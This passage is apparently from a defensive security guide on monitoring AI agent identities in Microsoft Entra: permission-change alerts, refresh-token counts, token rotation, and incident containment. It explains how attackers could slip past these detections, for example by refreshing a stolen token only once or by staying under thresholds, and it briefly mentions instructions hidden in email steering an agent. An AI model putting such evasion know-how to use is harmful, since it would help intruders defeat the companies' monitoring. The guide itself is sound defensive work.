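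Tracking how quickly permissions are added can miss other attacks too. An attacker may need only one powerful scope, which raises the count by one, just as a harmless calendar permission does. A patient attacker can stay under the threshold by adding one scope a week. Someone who spreads the permissions over several identities, as Midnight Blizzard did with its new applications, may keep the count for each one low. Staykov suggests tracing "introduction chains", in which one agent brings another into a task and the second then requests scopes. This could help detect permissions spread across identities if the company also counts scopes across the chain.

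Tracking how quickly the support agent gains scopes adds very little. The agent gained one approved scope and one unexplained scope in four months, and comparison with the baseline already identifies the unexplained one. For an agent like Aria, the company could keep the pace count as one of the suspicious events in the rule's fourth question and apply it to individual log entries. It should also count powerful scopes separately, so that a run of calendar permissions doesn't hide them.

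### A year of alerts

An invented company makes 2,080 permission changes in a year, or 40 a week. Four are malicious. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{malicious changes caught}}{\text{malicious changes caught} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The company tries three ways of alerting. Checking an alert takes 15 minutes.

| Alert on | Malicious changes caught | False alarms | Precision | Checking time |
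|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 4 of 4 | 2,076 | 0.2% | 520 hours |
| Unapproved changes | 3 of 4 | 104 | 2.8% | 27 hours |
| Unapproved changes with a second suspicious event | 2 of 4 | 5 | 29% | Under 2 hours |

The first method catches everything on paper. In practice, someone who has just dismissed 500 harmless alerts may well dismiss the malicious one too.

Alerting only on unapproved changes removes 95% of the false alarms, but it misses an attack in which the intruder had obtained approval. They might have taken over an approver's account, or sent a convincing request for a scope that an agent seemed to need. This method also depends on an up-to-date baseline. If administrators often make changes before filing the request, there will be far more than 104 false alarms.

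If a permission change triggers an alert only when a second event accompanies it, the company will miss attacks that leave only one trace it can see. For example, an intruder who controls an administrator's laptop might make a single change during office hours. In other attacks, the second event is in a log the company doesn't collect, or it arrives hours later. A rise in refresh-token exchanges could serve as the second event, but it would usually come after the change, and waiting for it gives the attacker more time.

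A second event helps only if it accompanies malicious changes much more often than innocent ones. Here it accompanied two of the three malicious unapproved changes (67%) and five of the 104 innocent ones (4.8%), so it was about 14 times as common among the malicious. The two events must also be separate. Microsoft notes that Entra records application and service principal updates as two audit entries. A poorly written rule could count the second entry as confirmation of the first, and every routine replacement of a secret would then appear to come with a suspicious second event.

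The company could combine methods by interrupting someone for the seven alerts with a second event and opening tickets for the other 100 unapproved changes, one of which is malicious. That is about two tickets a week, which one person can manage. The rule given earlier would interrupt people more often, because it doesn't wait for a second event when an unapproved change is powerful. The extra false alarms are probably worth it, because a new blueprint secret can quickly lead to control of a tenant.

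With only four attacks, a single detection can change the percentages a lot. If the strictest method had caught one attack instead of two, its precision would have been 17%. In a year with no attacks, all three methods would have a precision of zero, even if they worked perfectly. A company's false alarms don't show whether an alert would catch an attack, so the company has to test the alert.

### Testing an alert safely

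The safest place is a test tenant with no real users or data, using the same log export and alert rules as the real one. A test of an alert for new grants could go like this:

1. Create an application with an obvious label, such as "ALERT TEST, 12 October, contact identity team". Give it no secret or certificate, so that nobody can log in as it.
2. Leave it out of the baseline and file no change request. Tell one manager, who can call off the response if it goes too far.
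3. Grant it a powerful application permission and write down the exact time. A harmless permission would only open a ticket, so it wouldn't test whether the system can interrupt someone.
4. Record when the entry reaches the company's log store, when the alert goes off, and when a person starts to investigate.
5. Ask that person which application gained access, what it can do and who approved it. They should work this out from the alert and the logs before anyone explains the test.
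6. Revoke the grant, delete the application, and check that both actions appear in the log.

Recording separately when the log entry arrives, when the alert fires and when someone looks at it shows where a delay comes from. The entry might take six minutes to arrive and the alert another four, but if the person on duty doesn't look for an hour, a faster log won't help much. It's also worth testing once at night or on a weekend, when that person may take longer to look.

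The test may also show that entries arrive too late for the alert rule to find them. Elastic's rule for redirect addresses runs every five minutes and searches the last nine minutes of entries, so if it selects them by the time of the change, it can miss any that take more than four minutes to arrive. Okta's check for agents with risky scopes can't provide an immediate alert, because Okta updates the check's data once a day, after an initial setup that can take two days.

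The company should repeat the test by adding a new secret to a test blueprint that has no agents or permissions, then delete the secret. It should also make one approved change to confirm that the system logs it without alerting anyone. Since the real tenant may have different settings, an administrator can make one labelled, low-privilege grant there with the owner's agreement and check that it produces a ticket.

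## Measuring how often refresh tokens are used

An attacker who steals the support agent's refresh token and client credential can use the agent's existing permissions without triggering permission-change alerts. But to get a new access token, the attacker must exchange the refresh token at the authorization server, and that exchange counts toward the agent's refresh-token velocity, the rate at which its refresh tokens are used.

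### What to count

The count of refresh token uses should include successful exchanges from the authorization server's log. Refused exchanges should be counted separately, because even one can mean that someone tried an old or stolen token. Neither count is possible on platforms that don't log refreshes.

The overnight merging agent has no refresh token, so its count is always zero. For agents like that, the company can count requests for access tokens instead.

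The company also has to choose whose exchanges to add together.

| Unit | What a high count can reveal | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Someone using a copy alongside the original | With rotation, each token has only one legitimate exchange, so the company has to count by grant instead |
| One agent | A thief using several of the agent's grants | A small rise on one grant, if the agent has many |
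| One application | The theft of many customers' tokens from one supplier | The theft of one customer's token |
| Whole fleet | A very broad attack, or a fault that makes every agent retry | Almost any theft from a single agent |

If a company has 200 agents that each refresh 24 times a day, the fleet makes 4,800 exchanges a day. A thief who refreshes one agent's token every hour adds 24 more, which raises the fleet's total by 0.5% but doubles that agent's count. The company can get all four counts from the same log entries, so it doesn't have to choose one.

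### Working out the expected rate

For an agent that works in long stretches, the expected number of exchanges per day is

$$E = \frac{n \times m \times h}{L}$$

where *n* is the number of copies running, *m* is the number of access tokens each copy needs at once, *h* is the active hours per day, and *L* is the hours between refreshes. *L* is usually the access token's lifetime, or slightly less if the agent refreshes early.

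One copy of an agent that runs around the clock, using one one-hour access token at a time, exchanges its refresh token 24 times a day, or about 26 times if it refreshes five minutes before each access token expires. Three copies that refresh separately at expiry make 72 exchanges a day, but three that share one stored access token still make 24.

If the support agent uses the same refresh token to get one access token for mail and another for customer records, it makes 48 exchanges a day. You would expect the same number from an agent with one access token and a thief who refreshes as often as it does. An alert that doesn't account for *m* would therefore go off every day, even without a theft.

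The formula doesn't work for short jobs. An agent that starts every 15 minutes, runs for one minute and doesn't save its access token makes 96 exchanges a day, although it is active for only 96 minutes. For an agent like this, the expected count is the number of runs.

The owner should compare the result with a few weeks of logs and investigate any difference. Settings also affect the count. If an administrator cuts the lifetime of access tokens from an hour to 30 minutes, every agent's count roughly doubles at once.

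### Setting a threshold for a second holder

Suppose an agent refreshes its token 24 times a day on average, and a thief with a copy refreshes equally often, bringing the average to 48. An alert threshold between 24 and 48 should distinguish theft from normal use, but how well it does so depends on how much the daily count varies.

The Poisson distribution is a common first model for counts. It assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is $\lambda$, the chance of at least 40 exchanges in a day is

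$$P(X \ge 40) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{39} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

With $\lambda = 24$ this gives the chance of a false alert, and with $\lambda = 48$ the chance of catching the second holder.

| Alert at | False alerts per agent-day | False alerts for 200 agents | Days on which the alert catches a second continuous holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 exchanges | 2.1% | About four a day | 98% |
| 40 exchanges | 0.17% | About one every three days | 89% |
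| 45 exchanges | 0.008% | About six a year | 69% |

A threshold of 40 exchanges looks like a reasonable compromise. A thief who refreshes continuously for two full days has only about a 1% chance of escaping detection on both days. But at two exchanges an hour, the count takes 20 hours to reach 40, so the thief has most of a day before anyone is alerted.

Shorter windows give faster but less accurate alerts. In a six-hour window, the average is 6 uses with one holder and 12 with two. An alert at 13 uses would fire falsely in about 0.9% of windows, or seven times a day across 200 agents, and would catch a second holder in only 42% of windows.

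#### Regular schedules and bursts

Real agents don't refresh at random, and one that refreshes every hour on a timer makes 24 exchanges on almost every day, or perhaps 23 or 25 when a refresh falls near midnight. A threshold of 40 is far too high for this agent, because a thief could also refresh every hour for 15 hours and bring the day's total to only 39. An alert at 28 would rarely fire falsely, and after about 14 hours it would catch a thief who kept refreshing every hour.

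If an agent refreshes on a regular schedule, the times of its exchanges are also useful. If it always refreshes at five past the hour, an exchange at 3:40 is odd even if the day's total is normal. A restart could also cause an exchange at an odd time, so the owner should check whether the agent restarted then.

Bursts of work have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent runs for 12 hours a day, with one copy on quiet days and three on busy days, and half its days are busy. It averages 12 exchanges on quiet days and 36 on busy ones, so its overall average is still 24. Even if the count follows a Poisson distribution within each type of day, an alert at 40 would now fire falsely on about 14% of days. For 200 such agents, that is 27 false alerts a day instead of one every three days.

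Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts, but on quiet days a thief could use a stolen refresh token more often without triggering one. It would be better to calculate the expected rate each day from the number of agent copies that ran, which the system that starts the agents should be able to supply.

### A thief who refreshes once

A thief may need only one access token. The export at Cloudflare took three minutes, so a one-hour token would have covered it. If the thief refreshes once, the agent's count for the day goes from 24 to 25. Under the Poisson model with an alert at 40, this raises the chance of an alert from 0.17% to 0.30%. A thief who copies a working access token and finishes before it expires doesn't change the count.

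The company that runs the authorization server may be able to spot abuse much more easily than its customers can. Suppose an attacker steals the tokens of 700 customers of the same application, each with an agent that normally refreshes once an hour, and uses every token once within a single hour. Each customer can find one extra exchange in its log, while the company's hourly count of exchanges for the application doubles from 700 to 1,400.

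These figures are invented, not taken from Drift's logs. A slower attack would be much harder to notice. If the attacker spread the 700 exchanges evenly over 11 days, about as long as the known Salesforce thefts lasted, the supplier's hourly count would rise from 700 to about 703.

The supplier in this example is the company that receives the exchanges, as Salesforce does for tokens to its own service. The company that makes the agent may not see all of them. If a thief copies tokens from its servers and exchanges them elsewhere, those exchanges won't appear in its records.

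The agent's maker could have the agent log the time and token hash of each refresh, then match those entries against the authorization server's log. A refresh that appears only in the server's log may have come from someone else. This could find a single extra refresh, even for an agent that works in bursts. It wouldn't work if a thief made the agent do the refreshing or could change the agent's log.

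### Refresh-token rotation

Rotation makes the second use of a copied refresh token visible. At each exchange, the authorization server issues a new refresh token along with the access token, invalidates the old refresh token, and records the link between the two refresh tokens. In reuse detection, the server treats any later attempt to use the old token as a sign that two parties may have had it.

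Suppose the support agent holds a refresh token called R1, and a thief has copied both R1 and the agent's client credential. If the thief refreshes first:

1. The thief sends R1 and receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2. The server invalidates R1.
2. The agent's access token expires within the hour, and the agent sends R1.
3. The server recognizes R1 as an old token, refuses the exchange and revokes R2.
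4. Neither party can refresh. The thief can still use the access token from step 1 until it expires, unless the server revokes that too.

If the agent refreshes first:

1. The agent sends R1 and receives an access token and R2. The server invalidates R1.
2. The thief sends R1.
3. The server refuses, so the thief gets no access token. It also revokes R2, which the agent holds.
4. The agent can work until its access token expires, but then it can't refresh.

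In both cases, the support manager has to authorize the agent again. As Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, the server can't determine whether the thief or the legitimate client sent the old token, so it revokes the active one regardless of who holds it.

With rotation, a thief and an agent can't both keep refreshing from the same original token for a whole day, so the count never gets near 48. It may only go from 24 to 25 before the authorization server refuses a request, so the alert should be triggered by the refusal.

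Rotation isn't mandatory for confidential clients such as the support agent. Counting exchanges is most useful if its tokens don't rotate, because a thief with the client credential could keep using the same refresh token alongside the agent.

#### What rotation misses

Reuse detection works only if both the thief and the agent try to refresh. Suppose an agent works from Monday to Friday and stops at 6 p.m. A thief who uses its current refresh token at 7 p.m. on Friday can keep refreshing until the agent starts again at 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. If someone has retired the agent without revoking its grant, the agent might never try to refresh again. Counting token exchanges would help in both cases, since the expected number is zero.

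Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend that refresh tokens expire when the client hasn't used them for some time. This protects forgotten agents whose tokens nobody has stolen yet, but once a thief starts refreshing with a token, it no longer counts as inactive.

A thief who stays on the agent's server can avoid reuse detection by reading each new refresh token as it arrives, or by copying the agent's access tokens and never refreshing.

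#### False alarms from retries and parallel workers

An agent can reuse its own refresh token by accident. It sends token R1, and the server issues a replacement, R2, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent still has only R1, so it sends R1 again, and the server treats this as reuse and locks the agent out. If one reply in 10,000 were lost this way, 200 agents making a total of 4,800 exchanges a day would cause about one lockout every two days.

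Parallel workers can cause the same problem. Two copies of an agent read R1 from shared storage, and both try to use it to refresh an access token that is about to expire. The first gets R2, and the second triggers reuse detection.

The agent's developer can let one worker do all the refreshing and share the result with the others, which prevents conflicts between workers but not retries after a lost reply. A server could handle lost replies by accepting the old token for a few seconds after an exchange, but a thief could also use the token in that time without raising an alert. When an alert fires, the analyst should compare the two requests. A retry or a second worker is likely if they came half a second apart from the same server, while theft is much more likely if they came 40 minutes apart from different networks.

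### Tokens tied to a key

With rotation, the server detects a copied token when someone uses the old one. Tying a token to a cryptographic key can stop the copy from working at all. Lodderstedt and colleagues name two methods. With mutual TLS, the client proves its identity with a certificate when it opens the connection. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), it signs a short proof for each request. Both follow the same basic steps:

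1. The agent has a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It proves that it has the private key when it asks for a token, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. Each time the agent uses the token, it proves again that it has the private key. The receiving server refuses the request if the proof doesn't match the token.

A thief who copied only the token from a log or backup couldn't use it. A failed attempt might still appear as a refusal, which is another reason to count refusals separately.

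A thief who also copied the private key could do everything the agent could, from any machine that the network rules allowed. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but an intruder on the machine where it is stored could still use the hardware to sign requests, which would come from the agent's usual address. Once the company shut the intruder out of that machine, they could no longer use the key.

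If the authorization server binds the refresh token to a key but issues bearer access tokens, a stolen access token will still work until it expires.

The agent's client credential deserves similar care. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that clients authenticate with a private key, which they don't have to send to the server. According to Datadog, Microsoft advises against client secrets for privileged blueprints, and secrets, which are just text, easily end up in code and configuration files.

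### Microsoft's detections for agents

Microsoft has a built-in detection for unusual numbers of sign-ins. Its ID Protection product gives an agent a risk level based on its behavior in Entra. An edition of Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 lists six detections:

| Detection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sign-in spike | The agent signed in more often than usual |
| Unfamiliar resource access | It tried to reach resources that it doesn't usually use |
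| Failed access attempt | It tried to reach a resource without authorization and failed |
| Sign-in by risky user | It signed in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft considers risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marked it as compromised |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | Its activity matched a known attack pattern |

Of the detections Microsoft lists, the sign-in spike comes closest to measuring how often refresh tokens are used. Microsoft links these spikes to automation abuse and token replay, the reuse of a stolen token. The list doesn't include how large a spike has to be to trigger the detection, or how often the detection is wrong.

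ID Protection's agent detections may not cover the support agent's refreshes. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily record of edits to Microsoft's pages, shows that on 17 June Microsoft added a rule that when an agent acts on behalf of a user, ID Protection attributes risky activity to the user, not to the agent. The agent detections are for agents that act in their own name, which don't use refresh tokens. So if a thief refreshes on behalf of the support manager, any warning would probably appear on her account, and an analyst who checks only the report on risky agents could miss it.

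#### What "offline" means

Datadog wrote that it wasn't clear whether the detections were fully enabled, so it seems to have taken Microsoft's word "offline" to mean that they might not be available.

Microsoft's ID Protection calculates "offline" detections after authentication. They can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time detections. The delay lets the system use more information. According to Microsoft, the offline model checks other sign-in data once the sign-in is complete, and can close a risk now assessed as safe.

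The detections may therefore come too late to stop a quick theft. If the 48-hour limit applies to agents too, a spike that began on Monday morning might not appear until Wednesday morning.

#### Whether companies can use them yet

Microsoft removed the word "Preview" from its page about these detections on 17 June. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), a notice from the same day, gives early July to early August as the planned period for worldwide rollout. Customers need Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 to use the detections.

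Some labels were still out of date in late August, when a guide by AdminDroid, which makes Microsoft 365 administration tools, described the report as "Risky Agents (Preview)". The best way for a company to check is to look in its own tenant for both the right license and the report.

AdminDroid also says that Microsoft's template for blocking high-risk agents works in real time. Entra may block an agent promptly once its risk level is high, but an offline detection can't raise that level until the system has calculated the detection. The template starts in report-only mode, so it doesn't block anything until an administrator turns the policy on. Microsoft warns that, without a blocking policy, the system can record an agent as high risk and still issue tokens to it.

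Monitoring may also miss an agent that becomes active again after months of inactivity. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* describes a "Learning Mode" that suppresses behavioral alerts for agents with too little history, including after periods of inactivity. Microsoft has a separate detection for malicious behavior early in an agent's life, but the description doesn't make clear whether it also covers an old agent that becomes active again. A simple alert on the first token exchange after 60 days of inactivity would cover that case.

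### Combining the count with other evidence

A high count might only mean that the agent had more work. The network, the client software and the resources the agent uses can help explain it. Slack similarly recommends that companies investigate combinations of the anomalies it reports in its audit log, and doesn't suggest treating a single anomaly as an incident.

In Slack's example, a user's client software changes around the time the user downloads an unusual number of files. The user could be running a scraping tool. If the network address or session fingerprint is also unusual, an outsider may have stolen the user's session cookie, and Slack expects most organizations to investigate thoroughly.

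The same approach for the support agent might look like this:

| Refresh count | Network and client | Resources | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Usual | Usual | More work, extra copies or a retry fault |
| High | Usual | New | A new task, or instructions hidden in an email |
| Normal | New | Usual | A server move, or a thief who needed one token |
| High | New | New | Theft |

The third row matters because a company that checks the network only after a high refresh count would miss a thief who refreshes once. If an agent runs on two known addresses, a refresh from an unknown network should be enough to start an investigation.

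Microsoft's sign-in log may not show the IP address a refresh request came from, so finding the network may require a second log. The mail service's log may show where the requests for mail came from.

Slack's *Anomalous events* lists several checks that could help. For both apps and users, Slack can flag an IP address if it is on a network where the token hasn't recently been used, belongs to a cloud provider, or is on a list of suspected malicious addresses. But Slack checks for unexpected numbers of API calls and unexpected client software only for users, so a company whose agent works as a Slack app would have to count the agent's API calls itself.

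Companies can also list trusted networks in Slack, either as ranges of addresses or as whole networks identified by an autonomous system number (ASN). Slack doesn't mark traffic from these networks as anomalous. Trusting a large cloud provider's whole network just because the agent runs there would be risky. Anyone can rent a server from AWS, and the Drift attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from an AWS address. Trusting only the agent's exact addresses is much safer. Each update overwrites the list, so an administrator who adds an address also has to resend all the earlier entries.

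Slack suggests comparing the number of anomalies from one user with past totals. If no user has ever had more than three alerts for excessive downloads in a day, a fourth is worth checking. A company could also track the days when an agent's refresh count is slightly high. Five such days in a row would be unusual for an agent with a regular refresh pattern, even if none of them reached the alert threshold.

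### Measuring the error rates

The percentages for the threshold of 40 come from a model, not from a test on real agents. Slack and Microsoft describe their detections but don't give error rates that could be used instead.

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary of a talk by two members of Salesforce's security staff, gives figures from a system in use. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents. A model that looks for unusual behavior reduces these to fewer than 30 alerts a day. That is roughly 60,000 prompts per alert, which the summary calls a signal-to-noise ratio, but it doesn't show how many alerts were real attacks or how many attacks the model missed. The figures also concern prompts, so they don't measure how often refresh tokens are used.

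A company can estimate its own false-alert rate by running the rule on past logs. Over 90 days, 200 agents produce 18,000 agent-days, for which the Poisson model predicts about 31 false alerts at a threshold of 40. If the company finds 300, its agents are too irregular for the model, but if it finds none, they may be regular enough for a lower threshold. This estimate assumes that the logs don't already include a thief's activity, so someone should investigate the highest counts first.

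The company can estimate how many thefts the rule would catch by adding invented exchanges to a copy of the logs. It should try hourly exchanges for a day, hourly exchanges for six hours, and a single exchange, each at many different times and for many agents. The rule will probably miss the single exchange almost every time.

The company should also try this with real software in a test tenant. Two clients can start with the same refresh token and client credential, and each can refresh once an hour for a day. If both keep working, the server isn't enforcing rotation, and the log should contain 48 exchanges. If the server rotates tokens and detects reuse, it should soon refuse one client, and the other should fail at its next refresh.

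## Handling permission changes during an incident

When an administrator added Calendars.Read to the support agents' blueprint in August, the company's system only logged it. If the same change appeared under her account an hour after an attacker had used the agent's refresh token, someone should phone her to confirm she made it, because the attacker may be using her account. Changes that are usually harmless are riskier during an incident, because a new secret could let the attacker back in after responders revoke the stolen token, and a new scope could expose more data.

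A well-intentioned change can also undo containment. For example, if the support team complains that customers aren't getting replies, an administrator might re-enable the agent that responders have just disabled.

Until the incident is over, the company should treat every permission change as unapproved unless the person leading the response confirms it, even if the change request was approved before the incident began. Nobody should ask for that confirmation by email if the attacker might be reading the mailbox.

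### Responders' own changes

Responders also replace certificates, remove roles and disable accounts. In the audit log, a responder adding a new certificate to the blueprint looks the same as an attacker adding one. Responders should make all their changes from a named account reserved for this purpose, and record each change with the time, the reason and how to reverse it. An analyst can then compare the audit log with this record and investigate any change the responders didn't record.

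Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, recommends setting up this account in advance with the permissions it will need. The permission needed to revoke a user's refresh tokens depends on how privileged that user is, so an account that can revoke the support manager's tokens might not be able to revoke an administrator's. An account this powerful is attractive to attackers, so any use of it outside an incident or a drill should alert someone immediately.

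### The order of work

1. Save the logs and take a snapshot of all grants, inherited permissions and credentials. Copy the agent's own run log before anyone restarts its server.
2. Stop new consents and new credentials, so that the attacker can't open another way in while responders close the first.
3. Disable the agent, which stops anyone from getting new tokens in its name.
4. Revoke its refresh tokens. Otherwise a stolen one might work again when someone re-enables the agent.
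5. Deal with access tokens that are still valid, by blocking them at the services that hold the data or by waiting for them to expire.
6. Replace every secret the agent could read, such as keys that customers pasted into emails. An attacker who can still read the mailbox might collect the new ones too, so this comes after the first five steps.
7. Compare permissions with the access baseline and remove any that nobody approved.
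8. Restore access in stages.

The snapshot might take ten minutes, but the bulk export at Cloudflare took just over three minutes. If data is leaving now, the company should stop the transfer before taking the snapshot. A stream of reads at the mail service or the customer database with no matching activity in the agent's run log is a sign that data is leaving.

Disabling the agent early destroys little evidence, because Entra keeps the agent's record. But a thief in the middle of an export already has an access token, which may keep working after responders disable the agent, so the company should block the agent at the customer database first and disable it in Entra immediately afterwards.

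#### Stopping new consents and credentials in Entra

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to prevent anyone from creating agent identities. An administrator removes all assignments of the Agent ID Administrator and Agent ID Developer roles, and also removes eight permissions that allow applications to create agents or their accounts. Responders need to keep the Agent ID Administrator role on their own account so they can disable agents.

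One of the eight permissions, User.ReadWrite.All, also lets systems manage employees' accounts, so removing it could stop the personnel system from setting up accounts for new staff. Responders also need to remove AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All, which Datadog warns can let an application take over a blueprint by adding a credential. Microsoft's list leaves it out because the list is about creating agents.

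To prevent users from approving a supplier's agent, the company has to turn off user consent for all applications. If that would be too disruptive, Microsoft suggests leaving consent on and blocking the agents with Conditional Access, Entra's rules for when it issues tokens. Three policies together put a reversible hold on agents throughout the tenant. One blocks agent identities, another blocks agents' own user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents or having agents act for them.

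Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode before enforcing them, to see which agents would stop working. This is best done long before an incident, when there is time to read the reports. The hold on agent identities doesn't cover agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry that Entra treats as ordinary applications, so responders need a separate list of those agents.

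### What still works after the revocation

In this hypothetical incident, an attacker has copied the European support agent's refresh token and the blueprint's private key from the agent's server. They have also taken over an identity administrator's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The attacker exchanges the refresh token, and the mail service logs requests from an unfamiliar address |
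| 09:20 | The administrator's account adds Files.Read.All to the blueprint, and the support agent inherits it |
| 09:35 | The same account adds a secret to the invoicing application, an ordinary application that can read every invoice |
| 09:55 | The attacker exchanges the refresh token again and gets a one-hour access token for mail |
| 10:10 | Responders revoke the refresh token |

Suppose the responders do nothing else.

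| What the attacker has | At 10:30 | At 11:30 | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refresh token | Refused | Refused | The revocation at 10:10 |
| The access token from 09:55 | Works | Expired at 10:55 | A block at the mail service, or expiry |
| Files.Read.All | Still in the agent's permissions | Still in the agent's permissions | Removing it from the blueprint |
| The secret on the invoicing application | Works | Works | Deleting the secret |
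| The blueprint's private key | Works for agents that act alone | Works for agents that act alone | Disabling the blueprint, then replacing its certificate |
| The administrator's account | Works | Works | Disabling the account, then resetting its password and login factors |
| Keys found in customers' emails | Work | Work | Replacing each key at the service that issued it |

A responder who watched only the support agent would see its token refreshes fail after 10:10 and the unfamiliar mail requests stop at 10:55. The incident would appear to be over while the attacker was still copying invoices.

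The 09:00 refresh suggests that the private key was stolen. The support agent can't refresh its tokens without the blueprint's credential, so whoever made the refresh either had a copy of the key or was working from the agent's server. They could use the same key to get tokens for the overnight merging agent.

Files.Read.All doesn't help an attacker whose refresh token no longer works. But if the support manager reauthorizes the agent before anyone removes the scope, the new token may include access to files, and an attacker who is still on the agent's server can copy that token.

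After each repair, tokens issued earlier may still work until they expire. If responders delete the invoicing secret at 11:30, a one-hour token that the attacker obtained with it at 11:29 will work until 12:29. Responders should record the latest time each token could have been issued and add its lifetime to find when it will have expired.

### Disabling, deleting, revoking and rotating

Responders can easily confuse these four actions. Rotating a credential here means replacing a secret or certificate, which is different from refresh-token rotation.

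| Action in Entra | What it stops | What may still work | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Its access tokens, and other agents under the blueprint | Yes |
| Disable a blueprint | New tokens for all its agents | Access tokens already issued | Yes |
| Delete a blueprint | New tokens for all its agents, whose records Entra also deletes later | Access tokens already issued | For 30 days |
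| Revoke a user's refresh tokens | Refreshes by applications acting for that user | Access tokens, and agents that act alone | No; the user logs in again |
| Rotate a credential | New tokens for anyone with the old one, after its removal | Access tokens, and any other credential on the same blueprint or application | Yes, but that would let the thief back in |

An administrator can disable an agent under Entra ID > Agents > Agent identities, or a blueprint under Agent blueprints. In July 2026 Datadog wrote that this was possible only on the Entra website, but Rencore's *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* describes a "kill switch" that disables a blueprint through Microsoft's API, by setting `accountEnabled` to false on the account that represents it. A company should test the switch before relying on it in an emergency.

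Responders can deactivate an ordinary application such as the invoicing one. According to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, the application immediately stops receiving new access tokens but keeps its settings, and existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

Deleting an agent can wait until the investigation is over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revoking access with deleting the record of it. A disabled agent counts as suspended, and its permissions remain available for comparison with the baseline.

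When someone deletes a blueprint in Entra, a background task deletes its agents, sometimes hours or days later. Microsoft says the audit log shows an actor called "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no application ID, which an analyst could easily mistake for an attack. If responders restore the account that represents the blueprint after the task has run, they also have to restore each agent individually.

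According to one Microsoft page, the background task deletes agents' own user accounts, but according to another, the accounts remain, unable to authenticate, until an administrator deletes them. Responders should therefore check whether the accounts still exist.

Entra can't revoke all access. Microsoft warns that applications can issue their own session tokens and must revoke these themselves. For example, if the attacker has used a stolen login link to enter a billing system, disabling the agent won't log them out.

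### Telling other services to end access

An ordinary Entra access token usually keeps working after an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, for up to 90 minutes. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by ERNW, a security company that tested the system, explains that this happens because services check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting Entra.

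OAuth introspection is a standard way for a service to check whether a token is still valid. Entra doesn't offer it because Microsoft considers an extra check on every request too much overhead. Microsoft also tried shortening access token lifetimes, but found that this made services less reliable without removing the risk.

The alternative is for the login system to tell other services when something has changed. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for these messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines several of them. Here is how it could work at the support company:

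1. The company connects its login system, the transmitter, to its customer database, the receiver.
2. A responder ends the support agent's session.
3. The login system sends the database a signed "session revoked" message, which identifies the session and can include the time.
4. The database checks the signature and refuses further requests from that session, even if the access token hasn't expired.

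*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for changed credentials, token claims and risk levels, as well as for revoked sessions. For example, a message about changed claims could notify the database that a role has lost some of its permissions.

The standard covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. Its list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not client secrets or refresh tokens. Two services can add these types by agreement, but until they do, the login system has no standard way to report the new secret on the invoicing application.

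#### Who supports these signals

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both standards as final in September 2025. Another document, which sets the minimum that products must support to work together, isn't final yet. The working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise it and restart the public review after receiving feedback during the first one, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

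Product support for CAEP is still incomplete. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, Okta can send CAEP messages, Google Workspace is testing a receiver in a closed beta, and the open-source login server Keycloak has experimental support for sending messages but hasn't finished its support for receiving them. A company would have to check what each service its agent uses supports.

Agents that act for a person may be the first to benefit from IPSIE, a profile that Okta, Microsoft and others are developing for employees' access to online services. ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか*, a Japanese trade article, reports that ending a hijacked employee's sessions under IPSIE would also immediately cut off any agent acting for that employee. This would help with the support agent but not the merging agent, which acts alone.

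#### Microsoft's version and its gaps

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is based on CAEP. ERNW could inspect access tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of those services had tokens with the marker that shows CAE support. These included Microsoft Graph, Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, but not Azure Key Vault, where companies often store secrets. Third-party vendors can't currently add CAE to their own services.

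ERNW measured how quickly the four main services refused a token after events such as a password reset. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Graph ranged from seconds to several minutes. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination, so the figures are rough. Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

If the 09:55 token had been a CAE token for Exchange, it would probably have stopped working by about 10:15, after the revocation at 10:10. But the client chooses whether to request a CAE token, and the attacker, who had the refresh token and the private key, could act as the client and request an ordinary one.

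A CAE token can also last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on events to end it early. ERNW saw this longer lifetime for only 7 of the 33 services. With a 28-hour lifetime, a token issued at 09:55 would expire at 13:55 the next day if no event ended it sooner. Setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access brings the lifetime back to between 60 and 90 minutes.

Removing a permission might not revoke tokens that already include it. Microsoft doesn't list removing a role or group membership among the events that trigger CAE, and ERNW didn't test whether it does. Responders who remove Files.Read.All should therefore assume that existing tokens still allow access to files.

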